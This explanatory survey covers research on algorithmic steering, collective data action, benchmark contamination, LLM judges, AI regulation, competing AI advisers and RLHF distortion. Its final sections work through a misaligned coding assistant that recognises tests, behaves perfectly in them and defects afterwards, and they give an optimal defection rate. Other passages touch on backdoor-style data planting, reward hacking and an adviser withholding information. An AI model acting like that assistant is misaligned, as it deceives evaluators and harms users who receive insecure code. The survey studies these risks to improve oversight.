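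In Tübingen the two researchers tried to measure how much a firm can steer people, and offered the results to competition regulators. From 2024 Hardt and his doctoral students also studied how to evaluate language models, which AI safety researchers also study.

### How far a firm can steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's **performative power** as the largest average change it could cause in a population by changing its algorithm:

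P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ].

The sum runs over the participants u in a population U, and F is the set of actions open to the firm. The data point z(u) describes participant u under the current algorithm, z_f(u) describes the same participant if the firm took action f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. (The supremum, "sup", is in effect the maximum.)

Suppose the crowdfunding site is announcing 0.6, and let z be a campaign's probability of success. Announcing 1 would raise it by 0.2, while announcing 0 would lower it by 0.3, so the site's performative power is 0.3. A firm that wants accurate forecasts has no reason to announce 0, because its prediction error would rise. Performative power therefore measures what a firm could do to people, whether or not doing so would benefit the firm.

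It also limits what the firm can gain. Hardt and colleagues prove that the performative risk of a model fitted to current data exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times P, so a firm with no power can do no better than ordinary learning. They compare such a firm to a *price taker*, a seller too small to affect the market price. The actual gain can be well below this limit. The crowdfunding site would reduce its loss by only 0.04 even with the best possible steering.

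Hardt and colleagues used strategic classification to study how competition affects performative power. A monopolist's power depends on how much people will spend to be accepted. In the example of the school that counts books, families will buy at most 19. With a single threshold of 69, only families who own between 50 and 68 books buy any. If the school could set a separate threshold for each family, it could make every family buy 19, so personalisation increases its power. But if an identical school competes for the same children, a family facing a stricter rule at one can apply to the other. In the model, two firms offering perfect substitutes are enough to reduce performative power to zero.

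Antitrust investigators usually begin by defining a market, which is hard when a platform serves viewers, advertisers and video makers at once, often without charging the viewers. Measuring performative power requires only estimating the causal effect of a change in the algorithm. But the result depends on which people, actions and outcomes the investigator chooses, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge in their survey that these choices determine whether the measurement has any legal relevance.

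### An experiment on search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and placed its own in an eye-catching box. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt used the case in *An engine not a camera* (2024) to test whether outsiders could measure performative power without the platform's cooperation.

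The researchers built a browser extension called Powermeter. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, chose an arrangement at random, swapped or removed some items, and then showed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for people to notice. The extension recorded which position a person clicked, but not what they had searched for. The researchers kept the changes small because an earlier experiment on Bing in the Commission's case had ended after a week, when its changes made the results too poor for users.

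Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, 45,625 of which remained after cleaning. Nearly 99% were on Google. Moving the first result down one place reduced its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. The Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom for a two-place drop.

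Whichever result stood first got the most clicks, even when it was normally second or third. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that every ranking they tried was therefore close to performatively stable. Clicks alone would appear to confirm each of them. However, Google's own order contained some information about relevance, since its usual first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did there.

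For searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, the researchers also measured the effect of the box and of advertisements.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Add the box | 23% |
| Add the box and ads | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add the box and ads, and move the result down one place | 66% |

Since performative power is the largest effect of any available action, the measured effect of one action gives a lower bound, provided that one person's clicks don't influence another's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner extend this to a rival shopping site in a thought experiment:

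1. Suppose 80% of the site's search traffic comes from Google.
2. Suppose 70% of those visits happen while the site ranks first or second.
3. In first place, the site could lose 66% of its clicks.
4. Assume the loss is a fifth smaller in second place, and cautiously use the smaller figure throughout, which means multiplying by 0.8.

The result is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30, so Google could influence about 30% of the competitor's traffic. This figure is large only if Google's share of the traffic and its control over clicks are both large.

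The researchers call this bound conservative, but its inputs vary in quality. The first is plausible, since the Commission found that comparison services got up to 82% of their traffic from Google in 2012. The second is an assumption. The 66% comes from only 3.2% of the recorded events, fewer than 2,000 clicks split among several arrangements, and it includes the effect of ads. Using the figure for the box alone, 53%, would lower the bound to about 24%. The researchers also recruited participants by contacting people personally, not by randomly sampling the public.

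The measure is meant for competition authorities. Carovano works at the Italian one, though the paper gives his personal views. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also cite a complaint in which the US Federal Trade Commission accuses Amazon of steering shoppers away from certain offers, and they propose performative power as a way to test such claims. An investigator can use the measure without knowing what the firm's algorithm optimizes for. That would be useful for studying an AI system whose goals are unknown, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply the measure to firms. Treutlein and Hudson, by contrast, wanted to change the goal a predictor learns so that it would have no incentive to steer.

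### Users who act together

People can also steer a platform's predictions by coordinating the data they give it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this **algorithmic collective action**. In a model that Hardt and others proposed in 2023, a fraction α of the population joins a collective. Its members add an unusual signal to their data and attach the label they want the platform to associate with that signal.

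Suppose a job site trains a model to recognise skilled freelancers, using profiles and labels that the freelancers supply. Some freelancers form a collective, put a rare phrase in their profiles and label themselves "skilled". The best model for the site gives each profile the label most common among similar ones. If most profiles with the phrase come from the collective, the model learns to label profiles with that phrase "skilled".

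Let ξ be the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. The probability S(α) that the trained model gives the desired label to someone who uses the signal is at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) ξ.

A small group can have a large effect, but only if it finds a signal that few others use. A collective of 1% of freelancers is guaranteed to succeed at least 90% of the time if one in 1,000 ordinary profiles contains the phrase, but only 1% of the time if one in 100 does.

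Changing a prediction is worthwhile only if the prediction affects something people care about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner represent a seller's revenue as

Y = h(X) + βf(X) + Z,

where h(X) is what the offering X would earn anyway, f(X) is 1 if the platform promotes it and 0 if not, β is the value of promotion, and Z is random noise. If the signal doesn't affect ordinary sales, each member gains at least S(α)β on average. With a 90% success rate and a promotion worth €100, that is €90. The more a platform's predictions affect people's income, the more those people can gain by influencing the predictions.

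The basic bound assumes that the firm knows the exact distribution of its data and that members control their labels. Later papers relax these conditions. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives guarantees for finite samples, which weaken if other people with the signal usually have a different label. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) allows several groups to act at once, but does not determine how large each group must then be to succeed.

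A collective can be at a disadvantage if it cannot change labels. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) calculates guarantees for a single collective that can change only its features, in a dataset of a million records. When the target label is "Excellent", the guarantee varies for collectives that make up between 5% and 20% of the data, but when it is "Poor", the guarantee varies only for those that make up 55% or more.

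Security researchers would call signal planting a *backdoor attack*, in which someone corrupts training data so that a hidden cue changes a model's behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner want to go beyond treating it as an attack. Their examples are gig workers seeking better conditions and musicians seeking more listeners. The same mathematics applies to a malicious group, so a defence against saboteurs could also remove the workers' leverage.

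### Models that have practised for the test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Hardt asked in a May 2025 blog post, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, why benchmarks had worked so well and how to keep them driving progress through what he called a crisis.

One familiar problem is *contamination*, where test questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. The score may then measure memorization instead of ability. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures reward hacking by AI agents on machine-learning tasks, lists contamination as one type of failure and cites Hardt's 2026 work for a broader account.

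In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied models trained on many questions of the same kind as those in a test, but not on the test questions themselves. This isn't cheating, but it makes comparisons with models that had no such training misleading. They propose giving every model the same additional training on relevant task data before testing it.

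Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied it to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which newer models had seemed to score higher for the same amount of computation. They found that this advantage disappeared after the extra training, and old and new models followed the same *scaling law*, the curve that relates accuracy to computation.

The adjustment also changed the evidence on *emergence*, where an ability seems to be absent from small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. When models had equal training on the task, accuracy began to rise at much smaller model sizes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that most instances of emergence disappeared, including some that the choice of scoring method could not explain.

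This matters for safety because a sudden jump in a dangerous ability would give developers little warning. If practice reveals the ability in smaller models, developers could test for it earlier. But the ability is no less real in a large model, and the result concerns benchmarks for which suitable practice data exist. The researchers themselves present the result as relevant to benchmarking and the study of emergent capabilities. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, a 2025 paper in Hardt's bibliography, takes up the same remedy.

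### When one model judges another

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers often use one language model to grade another. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) asked how much expert work this can save when the model being graded may be better than the one grading it.

Such a judge can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the judge answers 80 correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 95 because its 15 wrong answers match the judge's, while B scores 85 because it has only 5 wrong answers to match. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on yes-or-no questions, this reversal happens whenever every tested model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does.

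They also tried a less artificial case, using Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, to judge ten leading models. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed. Even a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time, as in one popular chatbot benchmark, can be biased by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points.

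The usual remedy is to have experts grade a small random sample of n answers and use it to correct the judge's scores on a much larger number, N:

estimate = (judge's average on the N answers) + (average of expert score minus judge's score on the n answers).

The second term removes the judge's bias on average but is noisy when n is small. The benefit therefore depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited judging, no unbiased method based on uniform random samples can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than a fraction ρ².

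Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most one half when a judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds. Such a judge can therefore save at most half of the expert labels, however many answers it grades.

Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right. The judge rejects all 5 wrong answers but also 5 right ones, so it agrees with the experts 95% of the time. Yet half of its rejections are mistakes, and ρ² is about 0.47, so a developer who would have needed 1,000 expert labels still needs about 530. In the earlier example with models A and B, the judge saves less than 1% of the expert labels.

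In the experiments, savings above one half were rare. With yes-or-no judgements, they occurred only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge express degrees of confidence increased savings a little, but they still did not exceed one half when the tested model was stronger than the judge.

The limit has exceptions. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the tested model could in principle reduce the number of labels tenfold. Such a judge might be possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues also mention using specialised judges with plenty of training data, and choosing more selectively which answers experts grade.

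They explicitly include safety benchmarks, which score whether a model responds safely to risky prompts. This is their most direct connection to AI oversight. The theorem is especially restrictive here if failures are rare. If a model responds safely 99.9% of the time, the limit applies unless a judge agrees with the experts more than 99.9% of the time, even if unsafe responses are fairly easy to recognise.

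But the theorem is about estimating how often a model fails, and overseers may also want to find the individual failures. The judge that rejected ten answers would be very useful for that, because experts could find all five wrong answers by reading those ten instead of all hundred. They would first need good evidence that the judge misses almost no wrong answers. The result is therefore a strong reason not to let a weaker model certify a stronger one without expert labels, but a weaker reason not to use the weaker model as a filter.

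### Safety research at the same institutes

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists Mendler-Dünner's Algorithms and Society group alongside three groups with safety in their names: AI Safety and Alignment, Cooperative Machine Intelligence for People-Aligned Safe Systems, and Safety- and Efficiency-aligned Learning. Working at the same institute is not evidence of joint research. The two 2024 papers on evaluation came from Hardt and three of his own doctoral students, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Nastl.

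Hardt and Mendler-Dünner emphasize society more than safety when they describe their research. On his web page, Hardt describes his work as basic science about machine learning and decisions made by algorithms, focused mostly on social questions, and does not list AI safety as a subject. In a May 2024 podcast from Cyber Valley, a regional AI research network, Mendler-Dünner discussed music streaming, recommendations and Google Maps, and asked whether AI predictions describe outcomes or shape them.

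## Cornell and other theory groups turn to alignment, 2023 to 2026

In 2025 several theorists who had studied incentives in machine learning wrote papers explicitly about AI safety or alignment. Most of them still used the Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a rule and the other responds, but the players were now AI companies facing a regulator, AI providers competing to advise a user, or an AI system facing its evaluators.

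### When a safety rule lowers safety

Two companies often contribute to an AI screening tool used in a hospital, one by building a general-purpose model and the other by adapting it to medicine. A law can put safety duties on either or both. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that a weak rule aimed only at the second company can make the finished product less safe. Laufer and Kleinberg were at Cornell, where Kleinberg had earlier worked with Raghavan on rules that encourage honest effort.

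Their model calls the first company the generalist and the second the specialist. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and brings it to safety level g.
4. The specialist adapts the model, raises its safety to s and sells the product.

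Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version customers pay only for safety, and each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds:

generalist's profit = δrs − c₀g²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²

Here δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs.

Let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.4, a level the product already exceeds. The generalist then knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the generalist adds nothing. By adding nothing, the generalist earns 0.200 instead of 0.188. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market, and the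 product's safety falls to 0.4.

| Minimum for the specialist | Generalist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |

A minimum just below 0.5 costs the generalist very little revenue, since the product will be almost as safe as before, but saves it the whole 0.0625 that it used to spend. With an even split, the saving exceeds the lost revenue for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that with these cost functions, for every split that gives both companies a share, some minimum below the unregulated level will backfire.

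They also let the companies bargain after learning the rule, as the second step allows. In their worked example, the minimum is 0.49 and the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The generalist takes 88% of the revenue, and the specialist's share barely covers its costs.

Regulating both companies can help everyone. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than they would earn unregulated. Each company's spending on safety raises the other's revenue, so without regulation both spend too little. Neither can trust the other's promise to spend more, but regulation makes the promise legally binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies call for regulation.

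The result depends heavily on customers paying for safety. A weak rule lowers safety only by displacing safety work the generalist was already doing, so the theorem does not apply where the generalist would have done none. That may be the case for catastrophic risks, where most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Laufer and colleagues also numerically solved 49,686 games in which customers pay for performance as well as safety. They again found that regulation backfired when the minimum was just below the unregulated level, but customers in those games still paid for safety.

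Laufer and colleagues also assume that the specialist can supply whatever safety the generalist leaves out. This is plausible for offensive language, which a specialist can filter, but less so for a dangerous ability built into the underlying model. They address worries about generality mainly through the mathematics, noting that the proof should extend to costs that grow faster than quadratically. They represent safety with a single number that covers everything from biased outputs to deceptive AI agents.

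### Competition among misaligned advisers

Hudson had shown that a company can keep AI advisers honest by rewarding them with zero-sum scores. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask when competition can keep advisers honest without these rewards. Their team included Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania and Emily Ryu of Cornell.

In their model, a user must choose an action a without knowing the state of the world y. Several AI providers know something about y, and each commits in advance to a way of conversing, as a company does when it releases a model with fixed weights. The user knows how each provider's model behaves, talks to all the models, and then acts. Each provider i has its own utility function U_i(a, y), which may differ greatly from the user's utility function u(a, y).

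The key condition, *approximate market alignment*, is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's. There must be weights w_i, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In geometric terms, the user's utility lies near the *convex hull* of the providers' utilities, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

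Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by two drug companies. Drug A suits 60% of patients and drug B suits the rest, but the doctor cannot tell which drug a patient needs. The doctor's utility is 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Company A's system has the same utility, plus 1 if the doctor prescribes drug A and minus 1 if the doctor prescribes drug B. Company B's system has the opposite bias, so the average of the two systems' utilities is exactly the doctor's.

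If only company A's system is available, it does best by telling the doctor nothing useful. The doctor then prescribes drug A to everyone, and the system's average payoff is 1.6 per patient, compared with 1.2 if it were honest. When company B's system is also available, it is no longer stable for both systems to stay silent. Company B's system gets −0.4 if both are silent but 0.8 if it tells the doctor which drug suits each patient, and every patient then gets the right drug.

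The general proof uses the same cancellation. It assumes that the user would learn the best action if any single provider switched to the behaviour that would help the user most. In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by switching, so the weighted average of their gains from this switch cannot be positive. That average is within 2ε of the user's gain. The user therefore does almost as well in every equilibrium as with a single, perfectly aligned adviser.

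The weak point is any bias that all providers share. Suppose both drug companies also gain 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes a drug instead of rest. No weighting removes this bias, and the closest match has an ε of 0.1, so the doctor could lose up to 0.2 per patient. Collina and colleagues argue that the condition may hold when companies have opposed commercial interests, when developers all aim at the user's goals but miss in random directions, or when providers have a wide enough range of goals. The second case requires the developers' errors to be fairly independent. If every developer trains on ratings that reward flattery, adding more developers will not average out the resulting bias.

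They also tested the condition with language models. One model wrote 100 variations of a prompt asking how right or wrong an action was, and another used each variation to score 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average of the 100 resulting judges had about 52% less squared error than the best single judge. With movie ratings, the reduction was about 71%. A simple average did badly, and for movies it was worse than the best single judge. The theorem is unaffected, because the user never needs to know the weights.

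The evidence for the condition is still limited. In the ethics test, the "human" whose judgements the other models had to match was itself a language model with the original prompt. The movie test used real audience ratings, and a third test on opinion polls used real respondents, with similar results. But all three tests measure average error, while the condition requires a close match for every action and state. Collina and colleagues point out that in one version of the game, the match need only hold for the outcomes that would arise in equilibrium or with an ideal adviser. Even so, the tests show that mixing models gets closer to people's preferences, but they don't establish that it gets close enough to meet the condition.

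The first theorem also requires that one honest provider could lead the user to exactly the right action. A second theorem requires only that she could learn roughly how good each action is, but it adds conditions. The user must honestly report her current estimates in every round of conversation, and she must choose actions that look better more often, instead of always choosing the one that looks best. Her information must also overlap with the providers' information instead of being useful only in combination with it.

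This guarantee is too weak to be practical. With two possible actions and a 1% chance of failure, the formula requires about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to ensure that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations might converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't prove that they will.

In the third theorem, which avoids this problem, the user tests every provider and talks only to the one that would serve her best. If that provider served her much worse than an aligned one would, another provider would do better for itself by offering the ideal service and winning her over. She is again guaranteed to come within 2ε of the ideal, with no assumptions about what each party knows. But she must find out in advance how well each provider would serve her, which is difficult if an AI system behaves differently during testing.

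### What comparisons leave out

Collina and colleagues consider a single user with one set of goals, but developers usually train one model for many people who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two answers, and the developer fits a reward to these choices and trains the model to score well on it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how well the resulting model serves its users on average.

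They measure this by *distortion*, a term from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted model could give users to the average utility that the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means users may get only a fifth of what was possible.

The standard model of a rater's choice, known as Bradley–Terry, makes the probability that a user prefers answer A to answer B equal to

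1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))),

where u is the value of an answer to that user. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more.

Suppose β is 10 and there are 100 users. For 9 of them, answer B is worth 1 and answer A is worth nothing. For the other 91, A is worth 0.02 and B is worth nothing. The 9 almost always choose B. The 91 have only a slight preference, so they choose A about 55% of the time, which is enough for A to win just over half of all comparisons. A model that learns to give the winning answer provides an average value of 0.018, about a fifth of the 0.09 that B would have provided.

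The comparisons barely show how strongly the 9 people feel. When β is 10, a person chooses the better answer 99.3% of the time if its value is 0.5 higher, and 99.995% of the time if it is 1 higher. A developer would need a very large number of comparisons from one person to tell these two cases apart, and pooling everyone's choices removes the difference altogether.

Gölz and colleagues find that *Nash learning from human feedback* has the best possible guarantee, a distortion of (½ + o(1))β. The o(1) term vanishes as β grows, so when β is 10 the limit is about 5, and the example comes close to it. The method trains a model without fitting a reward. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, that it treats training as a game between two versions of a model, each trained to give answers that people prefer to the other's. In the simplest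 form of the game, the equilibrium model wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative.

This matters when group preferences form a cycle. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no single reward can represent their choices. If the three majorities are the same size, the equilibrium is to give each answer equally often. But being hard to beat in a vote is a limited form of alignment, because a system can win half of all comparisons while giving users a fifth of the possible benefit, as in the example of the 100 users.

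Gölz and colleagues find that RLHF does worse than Nash learning. Its distortion is exponentially worse when developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, as they normally do. The distortion is unbounded if the pairs of answers shown to raters are not drawn independently from one distribution. The benchmark has to include the limit on drift, which the researchers fix in advance. If they had instead compared each trained model with the best model that had drifted no further, a method that left the model unchanged would have scored a perfect 1.

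These are worst cases, so they do not show how much welfare any existing chatbot loses. The measure also adds up utilities across people, which assumes that a utility of 1 means the same for everyone. Gölz and colleagues leave two main questions open. One is exactly how bad RLHF is, especially when the pairs of answers come from the model that training starts from, as they often do. The other is whether a little extra information would make it possible to beat the limit. In the example, asking people how much they cared would reveal that B was the better answer, if they told the truth.

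Some groups can also do badly when the average is high. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the question from the average user to groups. It cites Gölz and colleagues and a 2018 paper on *multicalibration* by Michael P. Kim, now at Cornell, and three others. A multicalibrated predictor gives probabilities that are right on average within each of many overlapping groups, not just for the whole population. At Cornell, Sarah Dean's model of changing tastes took part of its objective from alignment research by Carroll and his co-authors. Neither the multicalibration paper nor Dean's is a safety paper.

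### Raters who have reason to exaggerate

If a developer did ask people how much they cared, those who wanted more influence would have reason to exaggerate. Suppose a developer sets how blunt a chatbot is, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the average of what five raters ask for. Four want 0.5 and the fifth wants 0.8. Honest answers would give 0.56, but the fifth rater can raise this to 0.60 by asking for 1. The developer could use the median instead, which stays at 0.5 whether or not the fifth rater exaggerates. But the median also ignores the fifth rater's honest wish for more bluntness, so it discards the same information about strength of preference that Gölz and colleagues found missing.

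Cai and colleagues' survey describes three models of this problem from 2025. Two of them, *RLHF Game* and *Dynamic Bayesian Game*, study how to weight feedback from different parties and give them an incentive to report honestly. The third, *BIG*, analyses how several parties influence an AI model at once. These raters want to change the model, which everyone else must also use, whereas applicants in strategic classification want a better decision about themselves. The Tübingen work on collective action has a similar structure, except that it studies a group that coordinates its data, while here each party may act alone.

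False ratings also take very little effort. A family must buy books to look better to a school, but a rater can ask for 1 as easily as for 0.8. The developer therefore has to design a rule for combining ratings under which raters gain nothing by lying. Economists call this *mechanism design*, and Cai and colleagues conclude that training on feedback from people who disagree is partly a mechanism design problem.

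Feedback can also be performative, because a model may change the preferences that later raters report. Carroll and colleagues had modelled this in 2024 with a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind. Cai and colleagues treat this effect as part of a broader problem of changing values. Their general model represents people's values as a hidden state that changes over time and the system observes only imperfectly.

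### An AI system that may be facing a test

A user who tests several providers before choosing one needs the tests to predict how the chosen system will behave later. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the system being tested is itself strategic. The team includes Vincent Conitzer, who directs a cooperative AI lab at Carnegie Mellon University.

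Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. Such deception can also arise without anyone programming it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wanted to keep digital organisms from copying themselves quickly, so they checked copying rates at set times. The organisms evolved to copy slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time. An AI system could similarly learn in training to behave differently when tested, even if it had no desires.

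Kovařík and colleagues work through the example of a coding assistant. A company gives the assistant 1,000 test tasks and releases it only if it writes secure code in every one. After release, people will use it 10,000 times. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it prefers to write code with security holes once it is in use. Kovařík and colleagues call writing such code *defecting*.

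A strategic assistant that can recognise tests will behave perfectly in all 1,000 of them and defect whenever it likes afterwards, so passing is no evidence of how it will behave in use. A simple safety argument leaves out this possibility by assuming that a misaligned assistant defects at a fixed rate. At a rate of 1%, for example, such an assistant would pass every test less than once in 20,000 attempts, so the company could feel safe if its own assistant passed.

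In the most favourable case, the tests look exactly like real use, and the assistant does not remember earlier tasks. It must then choose one probability of defecting, p, for tests and real use alike. Suppose it gains 1 from each defection after release, u from each piece of secure code after release, and 0 if the company never releases it. It will choose the p that maximises

(1 − p)^1000 × [p + (1 − p)u] × 10,000,

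which is the chance of passing times what it gains if it passes.

If u is 0, the best p is about 1 in 1,000. A misaligned assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it will write about 10 security holes. Of the assistants that pass, 27% are misaligned. More tests would limit the damage without catching more misaligned assistants. With 10,000 tests, a misaligned assistant would still pass 37% of the time, but it would write only about one security hole afterwards.

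The formula is extremely sensitive to u, which nobody can observe.

| Value of secure code to the assistant (u) | Rate of defection | Chance of passing | Security holes after release, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| −0.001 | 0.2% | 14% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A misaligned assistant that gets even slight value from being in use will behave perfectly, because a single mistake in testing would prevent all 10,000 uses. One that slightly dislikes doing honest work will almost certainly fail the tests. So the effect of even completely realistic tests depends on goals that the company does not know.

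Realism is an equally strong assumption. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that occasionally sees unmistakable proof of where it is. Suppose that 1% of real uses contain such proof and that tests contain none. If u is 0, the assistant's best strategy is to write insecure code only in that 1%. It will pass every test and then write about 100 security holes, however many tests the company adds. With 1,000 tests, the strategy is worthwhile once about one real use in 1,000 is recognisable. The company does better in the opposite case, where tests are often recognisable but real use is not. The assistant will then treat any task without such proof as probably real and defect, so the company can catch it whenever a test lacks that proof.

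The assistant might also do harm that the company cannot recognise, such as leaving a weakness that looks like bad luck. A misaligned assistant would then never write fully secure code, because subtle harm carries no risk for it. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the favourable case does not prove that enough tests can make harm as small as one likes. They offer these models as a way to find flaws in arguments for an AI system's safety, not as estimates of real risk.

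Kovařík and colleagues say people are guessing about future methods and future systems when they expect companies to make tests indistinguishable from reality, or to detect scheming by examining a model's internal workings. They add that a system might also learn to mislead people who examine its internals. They also consider the evidence far from conclusive for the opposite worry, held by others, that testing will fail for very advanced systems and that research on it creates a false sense of safety.

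### Testing an AI system and classifying people

The evaluation game resembles strategic classification in its order of moves. A lender publishes a cutoff, and applicants respond to it. Similarly, the company adopts a policy of releasing the assistant only if it passes every test, and a misaligned assistant responds to that policy. But applicants know they are applying for a loan, whereas the company's best hope is that the assistant can never distinguish tests from real use and so has to behave the same way in both.

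The two settings differ more in what gaming requires. Applicants must spend effort or money to change their features, so a school or lender can keep out unqualified ones by raising its bar. An assistant that recognises tests can pass them without effort, so making them harder or more numerous achieves nothing. Realistic tests make gaming less worthwhile, because the assistant must then give up most of the harm it would otherwise do in real use. The company pays for the tests and its customers suffer the security holes, but the model leaves out the cost of testing, which Kovařík and colleagues list as something to add.

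An aligned assistant, which writes secure code anyway, bears no social burden in the model only because it is assumed never to make mistakes. If an honest assistant left a security hole in one task out of 1,000 on average, it would fail at least one of the 1,000 tests 63% of the time, and the company would throw away most of its good assistants.

The company will therefore be tempted to forgive an occasional failure, which makes its policy hard to commit to. Suppose it allows one failure in the 1,000 tests. The honest assistant's chance of passing doubles, from 37% to 74%. But a misaligned assistant with u equal to 0 will respond by defecting about 1.6 times in 1,000 instead of once. Its chance of passing rises to 52%, and the expected number of security holes rises from 3.7 to 8.4, including the cases where it fails the tests and does no harm. Similarly, a lender that lowers its cutoff to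 avoid rejecting qualified applicants also accepts more unqualified ones. The lender can learn from defaults how many unqualified people it accepted, but a company may never find a security hole that a capable assistant has hidden well.

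## Researchers who changed fields, and the fellowships and workshops they shared

Several people have worked both on AI safety and on strategic classification or performative prediction, and many of them studied or taught at Berkeley. Their careers are one way ideas could have passed between the fields. Some of these researchers brought a method or a question from one field to the other, while others may have brought only their training in computer science.

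### Dragan and Milli

Anca Dragan, who now directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, was already working on alignment when she co-wrote the 2018 strategic classification paper on social burden. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) dates the start of her alignment work to 2015, soon after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared. Before that, she trained in robotics at Carnegie Mellon, where she built robots that guess what a person wants from the person's movements.

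In a December 2023 talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan announced that she was taking leave from Berkeley to join Google DeepMind, where she would work on the safety of current models and more capable future ones. Her profile on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI, *Anca Dragan*, lists both posts. In an undated statement from her time at Berkeley, on the Future of Life Institute's page *Anca Dragan*, she was "highly skeptical" that progress at the time would soon lead to general AI. But she worried that even capable systems with a narrow purpose could have catastrophic side effects.

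Across her work on robots, lenders and chatbots, Dragan studies what happens when a system relies on wrong assumptions about how people behave. A system that learns from people needs a *human model*, a rule that relates what they do to what they want. Developers usually choose the Bradley–Terry formula for noisy choices. In her 2023 talk, Dragan called this model "completely wrong", though useful, and said that even a small error in it can have catastrophic effects on what the system learns.

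With β equal to 10 in the formula, people choose the better answer almost every time, whether it is worth 0.5 or 1 more to them. A developer whose human model is wrong by less than one percentage point could therefore misjudge how much the person cares by a factor of two. Dragan also described a more hopeful result, that a better human model guarantees a better estimate of the reward if the probability of a person's behaviour is a log-concave function of the reward (its logarithm never curves upward). She thought real behaviour probably comes close to this condition without meeting it.

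Strategic classification also needs a model of people, because a lender has to know how much effort or money people need to raise their scores. The question predates strategic classification, since Dragan had been asking similar ones about robots for years.

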